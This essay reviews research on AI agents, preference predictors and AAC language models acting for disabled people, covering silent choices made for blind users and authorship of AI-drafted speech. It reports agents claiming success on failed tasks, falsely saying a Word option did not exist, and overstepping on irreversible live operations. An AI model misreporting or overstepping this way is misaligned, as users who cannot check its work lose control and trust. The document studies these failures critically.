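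Nobody had completed and formally tested the language-model version by April 2026, when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) published *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They are encouraged by a study in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% is measured relative to people's own consistency, while the surrogates' 68% is the share of answers they got right, so the two figures cannot be compared directly.

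Language models are improving quickly, and we shouldn't assume that relatives will keep matching them at predicting a person's choices. We should therefore ask what would still be wrong with a very accurate predictor.

### Objections from disability rights

A predictor may attribute other people's values to a disabled person. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which most seriously ill patients rated needing care from others as the same as or worse than death. Many disabled people need care from others every day and have no wish to die. A model trained on those patients' answers could predict that a disabled person would refuse a treatment that would leave them needing care, even if they had always needed it. The 2007 rule has a similar flaw. Shalowitz and colleagues meant it for people who had lost capacity, but if a hospital applied it to someone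 who had never been able to communicate, the rule would predict that they would refuse life-saving treatment.

A personalised model may have the same problem, because it can fall back on the majority view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can adjust how closely a model follows the person's own material, and can test the result. They add that the fair comparison is with human surrogates, who are often wrong too. Relatives and doctors also have prejudices about disability. The reply works best for people who have written a lot. People who cannot type or speak leave little for a model to learn from, and the majority view is most likely to be wrong for them. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions as surrogates supported the idea of predictors, but participants raised concerns that predictors might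 be biased against minority groups or serve as an excuse to deny expensive care.

Even good personal data can mislead if the person never had much choice. Saikewicz had lived at Belchertown State School since 1928. A class action that residents brought in 1972, later described by the federal judge Tauro, asserted that conditions there violated their constitutional and statutory rights. His meals there would reveal little about his taste in food, since he ate what the kitchen served for half a century. Milder restrictions can also distort the data. A blind shopper's order history may suggest loyalty to one supermarket only because its website was the one that worked with a screen reader.

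The best answer to this objection is that everyone chooses from limited options, and that without the record we would have only other people's opinions of what is good for the person. Liacos accepted that life in a highly restrictive institution made Saikewicz's wishes harder to know, but insisted that the court should still try. This seems right, provided that whoever reads the record also asks what the alternatives were. Someone who ate porridge every day for years when there was nothing else has shown less about their preferences than someone who chose it over eggs.

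Another objection is that people often don't have a preference until they choose. Someone looking for a flat may discover on the third viewing that they care more about morning light than about the rent. If a model had predicted their choice and signed a lease beforehand, they would have missed the viewings through which they learned this. The philosophers Buchanan and Brock, quoted by Funer and Hempeler, make a related point about advance directives, the documents in which people set out their wishes for future care. They argue that a directive is evidence of what its author would want, but that writing it is also an act of deciding, much like signing a contract. Predicting what a patient would want involves no such act by the patient.

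Defenders of prediction can answer that an unconscious patient has no process of choosing to protect. They can also point out that most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stay stable, so people don't make up all their preferences on the spot. For people who can still decide, Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion by two of their commentators, Ballantyne and Style, that a predictor could draft an advance directive for the person to correct and approve. The person would then still make the decision, but might simply accept the draft, as many people accept whatever a form already contains.

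The last objection would apply even to a predictor that was never wrong. If a woman with flu asks her sister to buy her a winter coat, and the sister picks the one she would have picked, that is a kindness. But if the sister buys her coat every year without asking, because she doesn't think a woman with an intellectual disability should be choosing coats, that is an insult, even if the coats are the same. Barclay (2024), in *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect*, reports that many people who work on policy for people with cognitive disabilities regard surrogate decision-making as indefensible paternalism. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates two parts of substituted judgment, a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that acting on the answer is the right thing to do. More accurate predictions help only with the factual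 question.

The first of two serious replies is that people gladly delegate. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* pools four studies and estimates that about 54% of patients preferred to have a surrogate decide. The estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 17% to 90%) because one study found 2% and the others all found more than 57%. Still, many patients evidently want someone else to decide, and it would be strange to tell them that they had wronged themselves. However, delegating is itself a choice, so it justifies the sister's errand during the flu but not the yearly coat.

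Refusing to infer what a person wants, however, can leave them with no say at all. *Mental Capacity, Dignity and Human Rights*, a book on legal capacity under Article 12, discusses Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay. Sesha cannot speak and has severe to profound cognitive disabilities, but she loves music, especially Beethoven. If nobody were willing to infer this from her reactions, she would hear whatever music someone else preferred. The book also describes a fictional woman, Jess, who is 76 and has advanced dementia. Her son keeps her locked in the laundry under the house, but she has always favoured him and does not object. Getting her out should not require a theory of preferences, but a supporter who looked only at her present behaviour might conclude that she was content, while one who knew how house-proud she had been would not.

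This reply is convincing for people like Sesha and Jess, because the alternative to inferring what they want is ignoring it. It doesn't apply to most users of AI agents, who could answer if someone asked them what they want.

### Thinking as a prosthesis

A helper can support a person's thinking instead of predicting their choices. McCarthy and Howard quote extensively from the philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis, who ask how a person with a cognitive disability could form their own idea of a good life and compare a supporter to a prosthesis. A prosthetic leg does some of the work of a missing leg without taking over the walking. Silvers and Francis argue that a helper (they write "trustee") can similarly do some of a person's thinking without replacing the person's ideas with the helper's.

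A man who uses few words might brighten whenever he sees a horse. His helper arranges a morning at a stable and finds that he is frightened of riding but happy brushing the animals. They try a city farm, then a regular Tuesday there. The helper did the reasoning and remembered what happened each time, but the plan came from the man's reactions. No predictor could have worked it out from his past, because before the first visit there were no such reactions to learn from. Silvers and Francis want helpers to be energetic in offering alternatives in this way, and to move on from ideas that prove unrealistic.

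They also want to keep the helper's own personality out of the result. McCarthy and Howard object that people often trust a particular friend because of her judgement and because she cares about them, and some would not want a helper who had set that judgement and care aside. McCarthy and Howard prefer a comparison with an octopus, whose arms explore with some freedom while the brain keeps overall authority. Instead of neutrality, they ask that the helper be able to justify the decision openly in terms of the person's own outlook, that the person have a real opportunity to contest both the decision and the helper's role, and that nothing in the person's behaviour amount to an objection. The person can also reject a helper without giving a reason.

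These checks suit an AI agent better than the demand for neutrality, because developers cannot easily make a model neutral but can make it show which past choices it relied on. The checks also reveal that a bare prediction, such as "70% likely to refuse", gives the person no new option to try and nothing to argue with.

### An agent's small guesses

An agent that fills a gap from a user profile performs substituted judgment on a small scale. If the agent in the sparkling-water case had found lemon in nine out of ten of the shopper's past orders and put lemon in the cart, it would have acted on an estimate of her choice, as a surrogate does in a hospital. If it had picked the bestselling flavour instead, it would have worked like the population rule of 2007. The main difference is that a surrogate has to guess because the patient can't answer. The shopper could have answered, and agents usually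 guess to save their users time.

Saving time is a good reason to guess if the user also wants to save time. The lemon guess is harmless if the shopper has told the agent to fill in details like this, doesn't much care about the flavour, and hears what it picked and can easily swap it. She has then delegated a small choice, as people do when they send a friend to the bar. The same method can do harm on a benefits form. If the agent answers "Do you need help at night?" from last year's form, and her condition has since worsened, she could lose money without knowing that the question was on the form.

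Occasional errors also add up. Suppose an agent guesses right 90% of the time, far better than surrogates manage with medical choices, and fills twenty gaps in a weekly shopping list. If the errors are independent, it gets all twenty right in about one week out of eight. This hardly matters for groceries, but a long official form can have as many gaps, and one wrong answer may be enough to get a claim denied. As in the stroke study, a system can also score well on average by serving people with common tastes while guessing wrong for nearly everyone else.

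Profiles can also record the agent's guesses as the user's choices, a problem that relatives' memories mostly don't have. If the agent orders lemon and the shopper doesn't object, the order goes into her history, and the agent bases its next guess partly on that order. After a year, the record could show a firm preference for lemon that she never had. Developers can prevent some of this by storing the agent's guesses separately from the user's own choices and giving the guesses little or no weight as evidence of what she likes.

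## What choices do computer-use agents make for blind users without asking?

Sighted users can correct an agent's bad guess as soon as they see it, but blind users depend much more on what the agent tells them. Researchers have begun to count how often agents fail to mention a choice.

### Following an agent without sight

For *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) built OLLA, a computer-use agent for blind people who use Windows. Like the agent in the sparkling-water case, OLLA works in a loop, taking one action at a time. It gives audio feedback after each action, and the loop ends when the model returns "done". The loop doesn't require the model to mention what else it could have clicked.

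A sighted person can watch the pointer move down a page of products and notice the ones it passes. Blind people use computers differently. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-CUA Dataset*, recorded eight sighted and eight blind or low-vision people doing the same 60 everyday tasks on Windows laptops. Sighted participants averaged 52 mouse actions per task. The screen-reader users never used the mouse and averaged 179 key presses, most of them to move from one item to the next. They took 211 seconds per task, compared with 92 for the sighted group.

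The screen-reader users also waited for the screen reader to finish speaking and repeated actions to make sure they had worked, a habit the researchers call "verify-before-commit". An agent leaves little room for this because, as *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026) points out, actions on today's web often change a page before the user can inspect the result. OpenAI's Operator, a 2025 agent, made checking even harder because it ran its browser on a remote computer and showed users a stream of pictures. In a later study by Peng and colleagues, blind participants had trouble checking Operator's work because their screen readers could not reach the page.

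Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues also tested whether an agent could work the way blind and low-vision people do. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, completed 78.3% of the 60 tasks with a mouse, a keyboard and a view of the whole screen. It completed 41.7% with the keyboard alone and 28.3% when it saw the screen through a magnifier set to 150%. The keyboard test only roughly imitated blind use, because the agent still saw the screen and could not use the screen reader's speech. The low keyboard score matters more to blind people who want to follow the steps, learn them or take over halfway, because they need a route they can use themselves. Those who only want the task done have no reason to stop the agent from using a mouse.

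These tasks couldn't show which choices an agent makes without asking, because each had a fixed end state. One instruction was to add the first frying pan of exactly 10 inches to a Walmart cart, which leaves the agent nothing to decide, but people seldom give instructions that specific.

### One week of ordinary requests

In the field study behind the sparkling-water case, four blind or low-vision people spent a week making requests in their own words to an agent based on GPT-4. They used the web for jobs in fields such as accounting and teaching, and none had used such an agent before. Peng and colleagues excluded greetings, questions and 28 requests that could not have worked, such as booking a hotel on the retailer Target's website. That left 576 requests on 40 platforms.

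| What the agent did | Requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reported success, correctly | 189 | Tasks with only one possible outcome |
| Reported success but had failed | 113 | Adding "the cheapest" item without sorting by price |
| Reported success after filling gaps in the request | 107 | Leaving a flight search on the default travel class |
| Reported success after picking one of several valid options | 75 | Choosing one of three waters at the same price |
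| Did not finish | 92 | Getting stuck in a complicated menu |

The agent reported success 484 times, and the researchers judged it correct in 189 of those cases (39%). The rate is low in large part because they accepted a task as correct only if it had a single possible outcome, so they counted the water order as an error even though the shopper got what she asked for. Outright failures made up 113 of the 484 cases (23%).

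The 113 failures are execution errors, in which the result departs from the instruction. The other 182 are silent choices, in which the agent decided something the instruction left open without saying so. A stranger comparing the result with the instruction could spot an execution error but would see nothing wrong with a silent choice. For example, any bottle of the cheapest sweetened sparkling water would satisfy a request for one. Silent choices affected almost a third of all feasible requests. Many were probably harmless, but Peng and colleagues do not report how many the participants would have changed.

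A more careful request would have prevented some of the silent choices. A user booking a flight could have given the date, and one asking for the "best chocolate" could have said whether that meant the best reviewed or the darkest. Even so, one participant described losing track of what a site required when it had many fields. The 75 cases with several valid options are harder to prevent, because the user often can't know about the options beforehand. The shopper couldn't have known to name a flavour, because the three-way tie appeared only after the search.

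In 95% of the ambiguous cases discussed in follow-up interviews, participants had not realised that other valid options existed. "Without this interview I wouldn't know there were several choices at the same price," one said. The few exceptions mostly involved details they had left out themselves, such as the time of a meeting. The interviews covered six tasks per person, half of them ambiguous, so the figure may rest on about a dozen cases, although no whole number out of twelve gives 95%. Still, these users seem to have nearly always lacked the first condition of authorship, which is knowing that there was a choice.

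The agent's instructions partly explain this. They required it to ask for confirmation, meaning the user's approval of a specified action, before submitting a purchase, sending a message or deleting anything, but barred it from asking before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart. This is a sensible way to avoid pestering people, but the agent chose the flavour at an intermediate step. A confirmation request at checkout would have named the bottle in the cart, but probably not the two the agent had passed over.

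Participants still liked the agent. On the interview tasks, they succeeded 40% of the time with it and 25% with a screen reader alone, and took 42 seconds per task instead of 217. Agents are not always faster. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 325 seconds on the tasks set by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues, slower than the blind participants. For someone who would otherwise have given up on the website, a flavour picked at random may be acceptable if the shopping gets done. Peng and colleagues did not think users should have to accept this, and built an agent that pauses when it reaches such a choice.

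The study had four participants, so it cannot show how often agents make choices for blind users in general without asking. The two people who labelled the requests agreed well on which were ambiguous, with a kappa of 0.82 on the first 100. They agreed more closely on whether the agent had completed the task, with a kappa of 0.94, so outside observers seem able to recognise a decision point, but with more difficulty than a failure.

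### Three weeks on the desktop

Kodandaram and colleagues ran a longer study with a newer model. Eight blind people aged 24 to 68 installed OLLA on their own computers and used it for three weeks in 12 desktop programs, including Word, Excel and Zoom. They issued 1,258 commands. GPT-5 (the August 2025 version) completed 52.5% of them and got partway through another 34.3%. On the remaining 13.2%, it made no valid progress, got stuck in a loop or produced a wrong result. The researchers had encouraged participants to issue at least ten commands a day, so some commands may have been experiments rather than real tasks.

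Most of the failures the researchers describe are plain execution errors. Of GPT-5's 597 unsuccessful attempts, 147 involved actions that did not match the screen, such as looking for a control under the wrong tab. In 128, the agent didn't find an option hidden behind another menu, and in 102 it followed a familiar routine that did not apply, for example by treating OneNote as if it were Word. It lost track of earlier context in 61 cases, such as which spreadsheet tab had been open, and had trouble moving between programs in 44. In 35, it got the structure of a formula or similar command wrong. Among the 431 partly completed commands, it dropped one of the user's conditions in 89 and misjudged when to stop in 76. It once kept adding sheets to an Excel file because it did not detect that the task was complete. Some attempts went wrong in more than one way.

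An execution error can also take a choice away. When a participant asked for custom margins in Word, the agent failed to find the setting and reported that no such option existed. A sighted user might have seen it in the menu, but a blind user who didn't know Word well could reasonably have believed the agent and settled for a standard margin.

In 68 cases, GPT-5 picked a common default although the user had specified something else. When asked for a 3D pie chart, for example, the agent inserted the first pie chart on the menu, which was flat. This counts as an execution error because the user had specified the type of chart. But to someone who cannot see the chart, the effect is the same as a silent choice, since the agent has put its own selection in the document and reported nothing unusual. The researchers did not count true silent choices, where the command leaves something open, so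 their study cannot confirm the proportions that Peng and colleagues found.

The success rate covers only tasks that participants were willing to give the agent. Some avoided using it for banking, passwords or personal documents. Others stopped trying a kind of task after it had failed a few times, and some of them avoided similar work in OneNote after bad experiences with formatting in Word. The data therefore probably leave out many of the most consequential tasks. One participant said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important."

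Participants often wanted help with a task instead of having it done for them. They asked for an agent that could describe a chart or dialog box before they acted, tell them what had changed when they got stuck, and explain how a program is organised so that they could do the task themselves next time. Some blind participants in the study by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues similarly preferred an agent that suggests a next step or takes over a routine part of the work when invited. Such help can also protect users against silent choices, because someone who has learned that Word has a dialog for custom margins will not believe an agent that says it doesn't.

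Few people seem to ask an agent what a program can do when they first start using it. In the week-long study, only 12 of 616 valid requests were questions of this kind, such as whether Google Slides accepts a video from the user's computer. The number may be low because that agent was built to carry out tasks and its users were new to it.

### Four pressures on blind users

Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that more capable models alone will not solve these problems. They describe four pressures on blind and visually impaired people who rely on AI.

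Limited verifiability means that a blind person often cannot check what an agent reports, or can do so only with a lot of time and effort. Errors can also be harmful, as when an agent misreads the dose on a medicine label. Cognitive burden comes from listening to long descriptions while doing something else, such as crossing a road. Privacy exposure arises because getting help often involves showing the agent a home, a medical record or other people. Privacy exposure and the potential harm from errors would explain why participants kept their banking and passwords to themselves.

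According to Hu and colleagues, developers usually assume that users can check an agent's output by looking at it, that mistakes are visible and easy to undo, and that user and agent see the same things. A bigger model built on those assumptions would still act too freely for someone who cannot see. It might even do more harm, because the confidence and autonomy that developers tend to treat as progress are risky for a person who cannot detect its mistakes.

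The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Hu and colleagues collected 778 examples of assistance tasks from 417 publications. These examples reflect what researchers chose to study between 2012 and 2025, not what blind people did with agents, and only 100 of them concern digital reading and navigating interfaces. Researchers would need to test the models themselves to find out whether better ones make fewer choices without asking.

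### What better models change

Better models make fewer execution errors. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on simulated copies of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps. When the written instructions included every detail, GPT-6.1 Terra, a model from October 2026, completed 94% of 200 tasks, and the six models averaged 86%. The tasks differ from those in the studies with blind users, so the scores cannot be compared directly, but the best available agents no longer fail at half of what they try.

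The evidence on choices agents make without asking is more mixed, because training can reduce them but has not eliminated them. Peng and colleagues ran agents on requests from their field study and checked whether each one paused where it needed the user's decision. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model instructed to pause whenever a preference was unclear, paused at 19% of these points. Operator, which OpenAI had trained to operate websites and interact with users, paused at 59%, a large improvement that still left about two in five choices to the agent.

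Models released around the same time also differ widely in how often they ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models worked on office tasks with missing information and had a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

More capable agents can choose more defaults that users didn't request. Kodandaram and colleagues reran their participants' commands with four other models, all of which completed fewer of them than GPT-5. By their counts, GPT-5 replaced the user's specification with a default in about 5% of commands, compared with about 3% for the other models. The comparison is loose, because GPT-5 ran during people's daily work and the others ran on freshly opened programs. A likely explanation is that the weaker models often failed before reaching the menu that contained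 the default.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It tested five models on 48 computer tasks, each with one complete set of instructions and six versions in which the goal, the background information or the rules were unclear or missing. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded most often with complete instructions, but their average success rates on the incomplete versions ranked fourth and fifth. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that stopped to ask was usually scored as failing. However, the models' ranking stayed the same when the researchers estimated how the agents would have done if their questions had been answered.

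When the instructions left out a rule, such as a ban on opening certain files, the agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions. But they followed the unstated rule in under 5% of attempts and seldom asked whether any such rule existed. A user who forgot to mention a citrus allergy would face the same risk.

Huang and colleagues also varied the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked for clarification in 27% of runs with one harness and in about 9 to 11% with the other three. Companies that build products on a model can therefore change how often it asks without waiting for a better model. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which tested agents on 69 tasks in running computer systems, similarly treats restraint as separate from capability and as a property of the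 whole system, not just the model. The agents guessed when the target of a command was unclear, were hardly more careful when a mistake could do wide damage, and overstepped most often on live operations that were hardest to undo.

None of these newer tests involved blind users, and several used command-line or office work instead of shopping and forms. *EgoUseBench* is closest to the sparkling-water case. In 28 of its tasks, a person wearing a camera asks for something that could refer to several objects in view, and the agent may ask which one they mean. GPT-6.1 Terra ended with the right item in 23 of the 28 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 21, but the scores don't show how often either model asked. Chen and colleagues score only the final state of the website, so an agent that guesses correctly scores as well as one that asks, and it uses fewer steps. A developer who trains an agent for such a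 score has little reason to make it ask when a guess is likely to be right.

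## Whose words are they when AI helps a person with a speech disability to speak?

People who speak through a device usually see an AI draft before anyone hears it, whereas a blind shopper may never learn that an agent made a choice for them. But correcting the draft can take a minute of typing while everyone waits, so speakers may accept a sentence because it is close enough to what they meant.

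Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) ranges from notebooks and picture boards to tablets that read typed text aloud. Some people use it from childhood, for example because of cerebral palsy, and others start after a stroke or as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) gradually paralyses them. Waller, Griffiths and Kristensson (2025), in *What I Think about When I Type about Talking*, put ordinary speech at 120 to 185 words a minute. People who type with one finger, or by looking at the keys of an on-screen keyboard while a camera tracks their eyes, typically manage 8 to 10. In switch scanning, users step through letters or words and press a switch to pick one, averaging about 1.7 words a minute.

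At those rates, a six-word sentence takes a speaker two or three seconds, an eye-gaze typist about 40 seconds and a switch user three and a half minutes. A pause of more than three seconds is awkward. According to *It's Complicated* (2026), the gap can lead conversation partners to think less of the AAC user.

### From one word to a whole reply

AAC devices predicted words long before today's language models. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025) lists other kinds of help, including retrieving stored phrases and expanding abbreviations. Newer systems also build sentences from keywords or draft complete replies.

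Suppose a woman's brother asks whether she is coming to lunch at their mother's. She wants to answer, "I'd rather stay home on Sunday."

| Kind of help | What she enters | What the program might offer | What she decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word completion | "I'd ra" | "rather" | Every word |
| Reusing her own sentences | "I'd" | "I'd rather stay home tonight", from last month | How much to keep, and the new ending |
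| Abbreviation expansion | "irshos" | "I'd rather stay home on Sunday" or "I'd rather see him on Saturday" | The sentence, which she then has to find in the list |
| Keywords to sentence | "home Sunday" | "I'm home on Sunday, come over!" or "I'm staying home on Sunday" | The topic, and which sentence comes closest |
| Whole reply | Nothing | "I'd love to! What time?" or "Sorry, I can't make it" | Whether to accept an answer |

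In the first three rows, the woman composes the sentence and the program guesses it. She can recognise a wrong guess because she knows what she was going to say. In the last two, the program writes the sentence and she decides whether to use it. "Sorry, I can't make it" would get her out of lunch, but it would be untrue, because she could go and would rather not. She can reject it, but typing her brother the true answer would take her 40 seconds.

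To draft a whole reply, the program also needs the question, so a microphone may have to pick up her brother's words. *It's Complicated* leaves open whether AAC users, or the people around them, would want that.

### Finding a sentence the user already has in mind

*Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2023) tests abbreviation expansion in a system called SpeakFaster. The user types the first letter of each word, and a language model returns up to five possible sentences. In one example, someone types "ishpitb" for "I saw him play in the bedroom" and gets "I saw him play in the backyard". They can select "backyard" to see other words that begin with b, or spell out part of "bedroom" as a hint. If every guess fails, they can spell out the whole sentence, so the system never stops them from saying what they want.

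In simulations, the model found about two-thirds of the sentences from their initials alone when it had the earlier conversation, and roughly half as many when it did not. The researchers then tested the system with 19 people who did not use AAC and typed on phones by hand. It saved them many keystrokes but no time overall. They were about 13% faster when copying a script and 10% slower when writing their own replies.

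Two men with ALS who typed by eye gaze gained more speed, because each keystroke took them so much effort. One went from 4.05 to 6.54 words a minute on scripted dialogue. He went from 4.37 to 6.38 when he wrote his own replies, but he wrote too few to rule out chance. The other man averaged 10.4 words a minute over 27 phrases, compared with 8.1 in his daily life.

The first man needed about 13 seconds to choose from a list of sentences when he was following a script, and about 21 seconds when the words were his own. He uses this time partly to check that the sentence is his, though a designer might see it as time to cut. In scripted tests, researchers can compare the output with the script, but in free conversation only the speaker knows what the sentence should have been. Counting wrong words doesn't help much, since replacing "bedroom" with "backyard" changes the meaning of a sentence but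 counts as only one error. *It's Complicated* suggests using language models to judge whether a text preserves the user's intention, but they would still need some independent evidence of what that intention was.

### Giving up control for a faster joke

In *The less I type, the better*, Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023) had 12 users of augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) try live suggestions from a language model. The model extended their short replies, answered questions about their lives and worded requests for help. The participants thought this could save time and effort, but they wanted the phrases to reflect their own style. Other AAC users have worried that people would think they were lazy or unable to communicate if they relied on generated text.

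Time pressure may change these priorities. Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues studied jokes, which depend on timing, in *Why So Serious?* (2024). Tobias Weinberg, the lead author, uses AAC himself and often finishes typing a joke after its moment has passed. The team interviewed seven AAC users and built four interfaces, which five of the seven then tried in role-played chats with a researcher.

One interface showed a live transcript and let users pick the remark they wanted to joke about. Another offered keywords from the conversation. A third took users through keywords and associations, then spoke the chosen joke at once, without letting them edit it. The fourth, called Full-auto, displayed the joke the model rated best.

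Two of the four people who tried Full-auto liked it best, because it was simple. When the researcher asked one of them what she thought of pineapple on pizza, she let the model answer that it was like "a funky dance party in your mouth". The team was surprised that she let it answer a question about her own taste. She said of the suggestions, "It matched my intentions and also influenced it."

Weinberg and colleagues plausibly conclude that AAC users will trade some control for speed when timing is critical, but the ratings suggest that the trade is often unnecessary. The transcript interface scored best both for matching what users meant and for timing, because picking a remark was quicker than waiting for a suitable joke. Two participants, who used a joystick and eye gaze, had trouble scrolling through it. Another participant asked Full-auto for a new joke at least 24 times, used three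 after editing them, and otherwise typed their own. The eye-gaze user ignored all of Full-auto's suggestions, possibly because his on-screen keyboard covered them.

### A model trained on one person

If generic suggestions sound like somebody else, an obvious remedy is to train the model on the user's own words. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) describes how Weinberg tried this on himself. He collected 19,764 of his messages over seven months, trained GPT-4.1-mini (a small OpenAI model) on them, and used the result from June to August 2025. The model continued his sentences in grey text, and he could accept a suggestion up to any word he chose.

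He accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, or about 2%, and in 114 of those he took every suggested word. In his diary, he rated his control over his voice an average of 3.94 out of 5. The model mixed English and Argentine Spanish much as he does, and when he began to explain knishes to a colleague, it finished the definition in his tone. When he was in a hurry at an airport, he rejected all 130 suggestions.

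He had not planned some of the words he accepted. While he was describing a study, the model added that its author had "later analyzed the themes in the responses". This was accurate and useful, so he kept it. Under the working definition, he was the author of that sentence because he read the addition, understood it and could have typed over it. He was less happy to notice that, over time, suggestions pulled conversations towards familiar subjects and vocabulary. He could not have seen this from any single suggestion he accepted.

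The training also changed how Weinberg spoke. Knowing that the app stored everything, he swore less and made fewer dark jokes, and once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. He and his colleagues filtered out offensive messages before training, partly so that he would decide for himself when to swear. The resulting model was more polite than he is. Its suggestions also mentioned his religious background when he was introducing himself to academics. Friends who read his screen as he typed sometimes took a suggestion for his own words before he had accepted it. One friend said he always wondered whether Weinberg or the AI was talking to him.

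This account comes from one man, who helped to build the system and types quickly, at about 31 words a minute without suggestions. Someone who types at a quarter of that speed would have a much stronger reason to accept a sentence that is nearly right.

Waller and colleagues propose a more cautious kind of personalisation in their prototype, GenieTalk. It predicts single words in the usual way, but the only sentences it offers are ones its user has typed before. The user can keep the start of an old sentence and write a new ending, so "I went home last night in a taxi" can become a story about the cat. Annalu Waller, who uses AAC in places where people find her speech hard to follow, said that with GenieTalk she felt for the first time that she was communicating with her own voice. Offering only past sentences limits the system's speed, but it also prevents the system from attributing new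 opinions to its user.

### The sound of the voice

Listeners also judge a speaker by how the words sound. In *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, Weinberg, Hong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 AAC users in eight countries about their synthetic voices, and interviewed six after they heard voices designed to reflect their backgrounds. Most found their current voice adequate for getting things done, but a majority said it was hard to personalise. Non-binary and transgender people, and those born outside the United States, rated their voice's match with their identity lower than others did.

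Weinberg had used Spanish voices from the wrong countries for more than ten years before he generated an Argentine one. Then ElevenLabs, the company behind it, updated its model without asking him, and the voice he had approved began to change accent mid-sentence. A user can therefore choose every word and still lose control of how they sound.

### Chatbot drafts and brain implants

Bradford Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, was the third person to receive a brain implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. He uses it to move a computer cursor. In 2025 he invited questions on the social network X, saying he was typing with his brain. Tangermann reports in *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies* that one of his answers had the dashes typical of a chatbot. Smith said he had asked Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, to turn his text into full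 answers. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he explained. On another occasion, when a friend wanted gift ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith picked the chatbot's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots.

Politicians give speeches that other people wrote, and people treat the speeches as theirs. Smith has a good claim to the same treatment, since he gave Grok material, chose what to send and took responsibility for it. But the public knows about speechwriters, while someone who reads that a reply came straight from Smith's brain will assume that he chose the wording. A speechwriter also works for the politician, whereas Musk controlled Grok's maker, the implant company and the network on which Smith was answering questions about the implant. Tangermann asks whether Musk could be influencing the answers, but offers no evidence that he did.

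Newer implants reduce the need for drafts by decoding the words a person is trying to say. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, describes two years of independent daily use by Casey Harrell, who has ALS. The 99% figure comes from controlled tests, according to The Register's *AI and brain-computer interface allow speechless ALS patient to work full-time*, and Harrell rated the system accurate 92% of the time in daily life. He has returned to full-time work. Tech Times UK's *Brain Implant Helps ALS Patient Speak Again as Daughter Rediscovers the Voice* (2026) adds that the device speaks in a synthetic version of his former voice. Neuralink is running its own speech trial, and Quintet (2026), in *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words*, reports on a company video of its third participant.

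Harrell's words start with his own attempt to say them, so his implant is more like abbreviation expansion than a drafted reply. But speech decoders commonly use a language model to choose between words with similar brain signals, so their mistakes are likely to form plausible sentences that a listener cannot easily recognize as wrong.

### Can suggestions change what people think?

A user might approve every sentence and still end up with opinions that came from the software. Jakesch and colleagues tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) by asking 1,506 people online to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that the researchers had set to favour one side. People with an assistant tended to argue for that side in their posts, and their answers to a later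 survey leaned the same way.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reports two experiments with more than 2,500 participants. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Most participants did not notice the slant, and warning them about it did not remove the effect. Suggestions also shifted views more than reading similar arguments as plain text did, so writing with the suggestions seems to matter.

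AI can change a person's wording even when nobody has deliberately biased it. In an experiment with 118 people from India and the United States, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) found that AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards American styles. Weinberg, Hong and colleagues cite work by Abdulhai and colleagues in which AI writing help systematically changed both the meaning and the style of people's texts.

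None of these experiments was designed to study AAC users. The effect could be stronger for them, because rejecting a suggestion takes them more effort and they may see suggestions in every conversation. It could also be weaker, since experienced users such as Weinberg ignore nearly all suggestions. Researchers could find out by repeating the Jakesch experiment with people who type by gaze. So far, the evidence from AAC users is mostly remarks like the woman's that the jokes had influenced her intentions.

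### Facilitated communication

Disability services have already had one disaster over who was writing a disabled person's messages. In the 1970s the Australian educator Rosemary Crossley began supporting the hands or arms of disabled people while they pointed to letters. Douglas Biklen of Syracuse University brought the method, called facilitated communication, to the United States around 1990. Many of the people who used it were autistic or had intellectual disabilities, and others had assumed they could not use language. With a facilitator holding their hand, wrist or arm, they appeared to write fluent sentences, schoolwork and poetry. Some messages accused relatives of sexual abuse, and authorities separated families as a result.

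Investigators needed to know whether the disabled person or the facilitator was writing. In a message-passing test, the disabled person gets information the facilitator doesn't have, then tries to type it with the facilitator's help. In another version, each sees a picture that the other cannot. If the person sees a key and the facilitator sees a sandwich, typing "key" shows that the message came from the person, and typing "sandwich" shows that it came from the facilitator.

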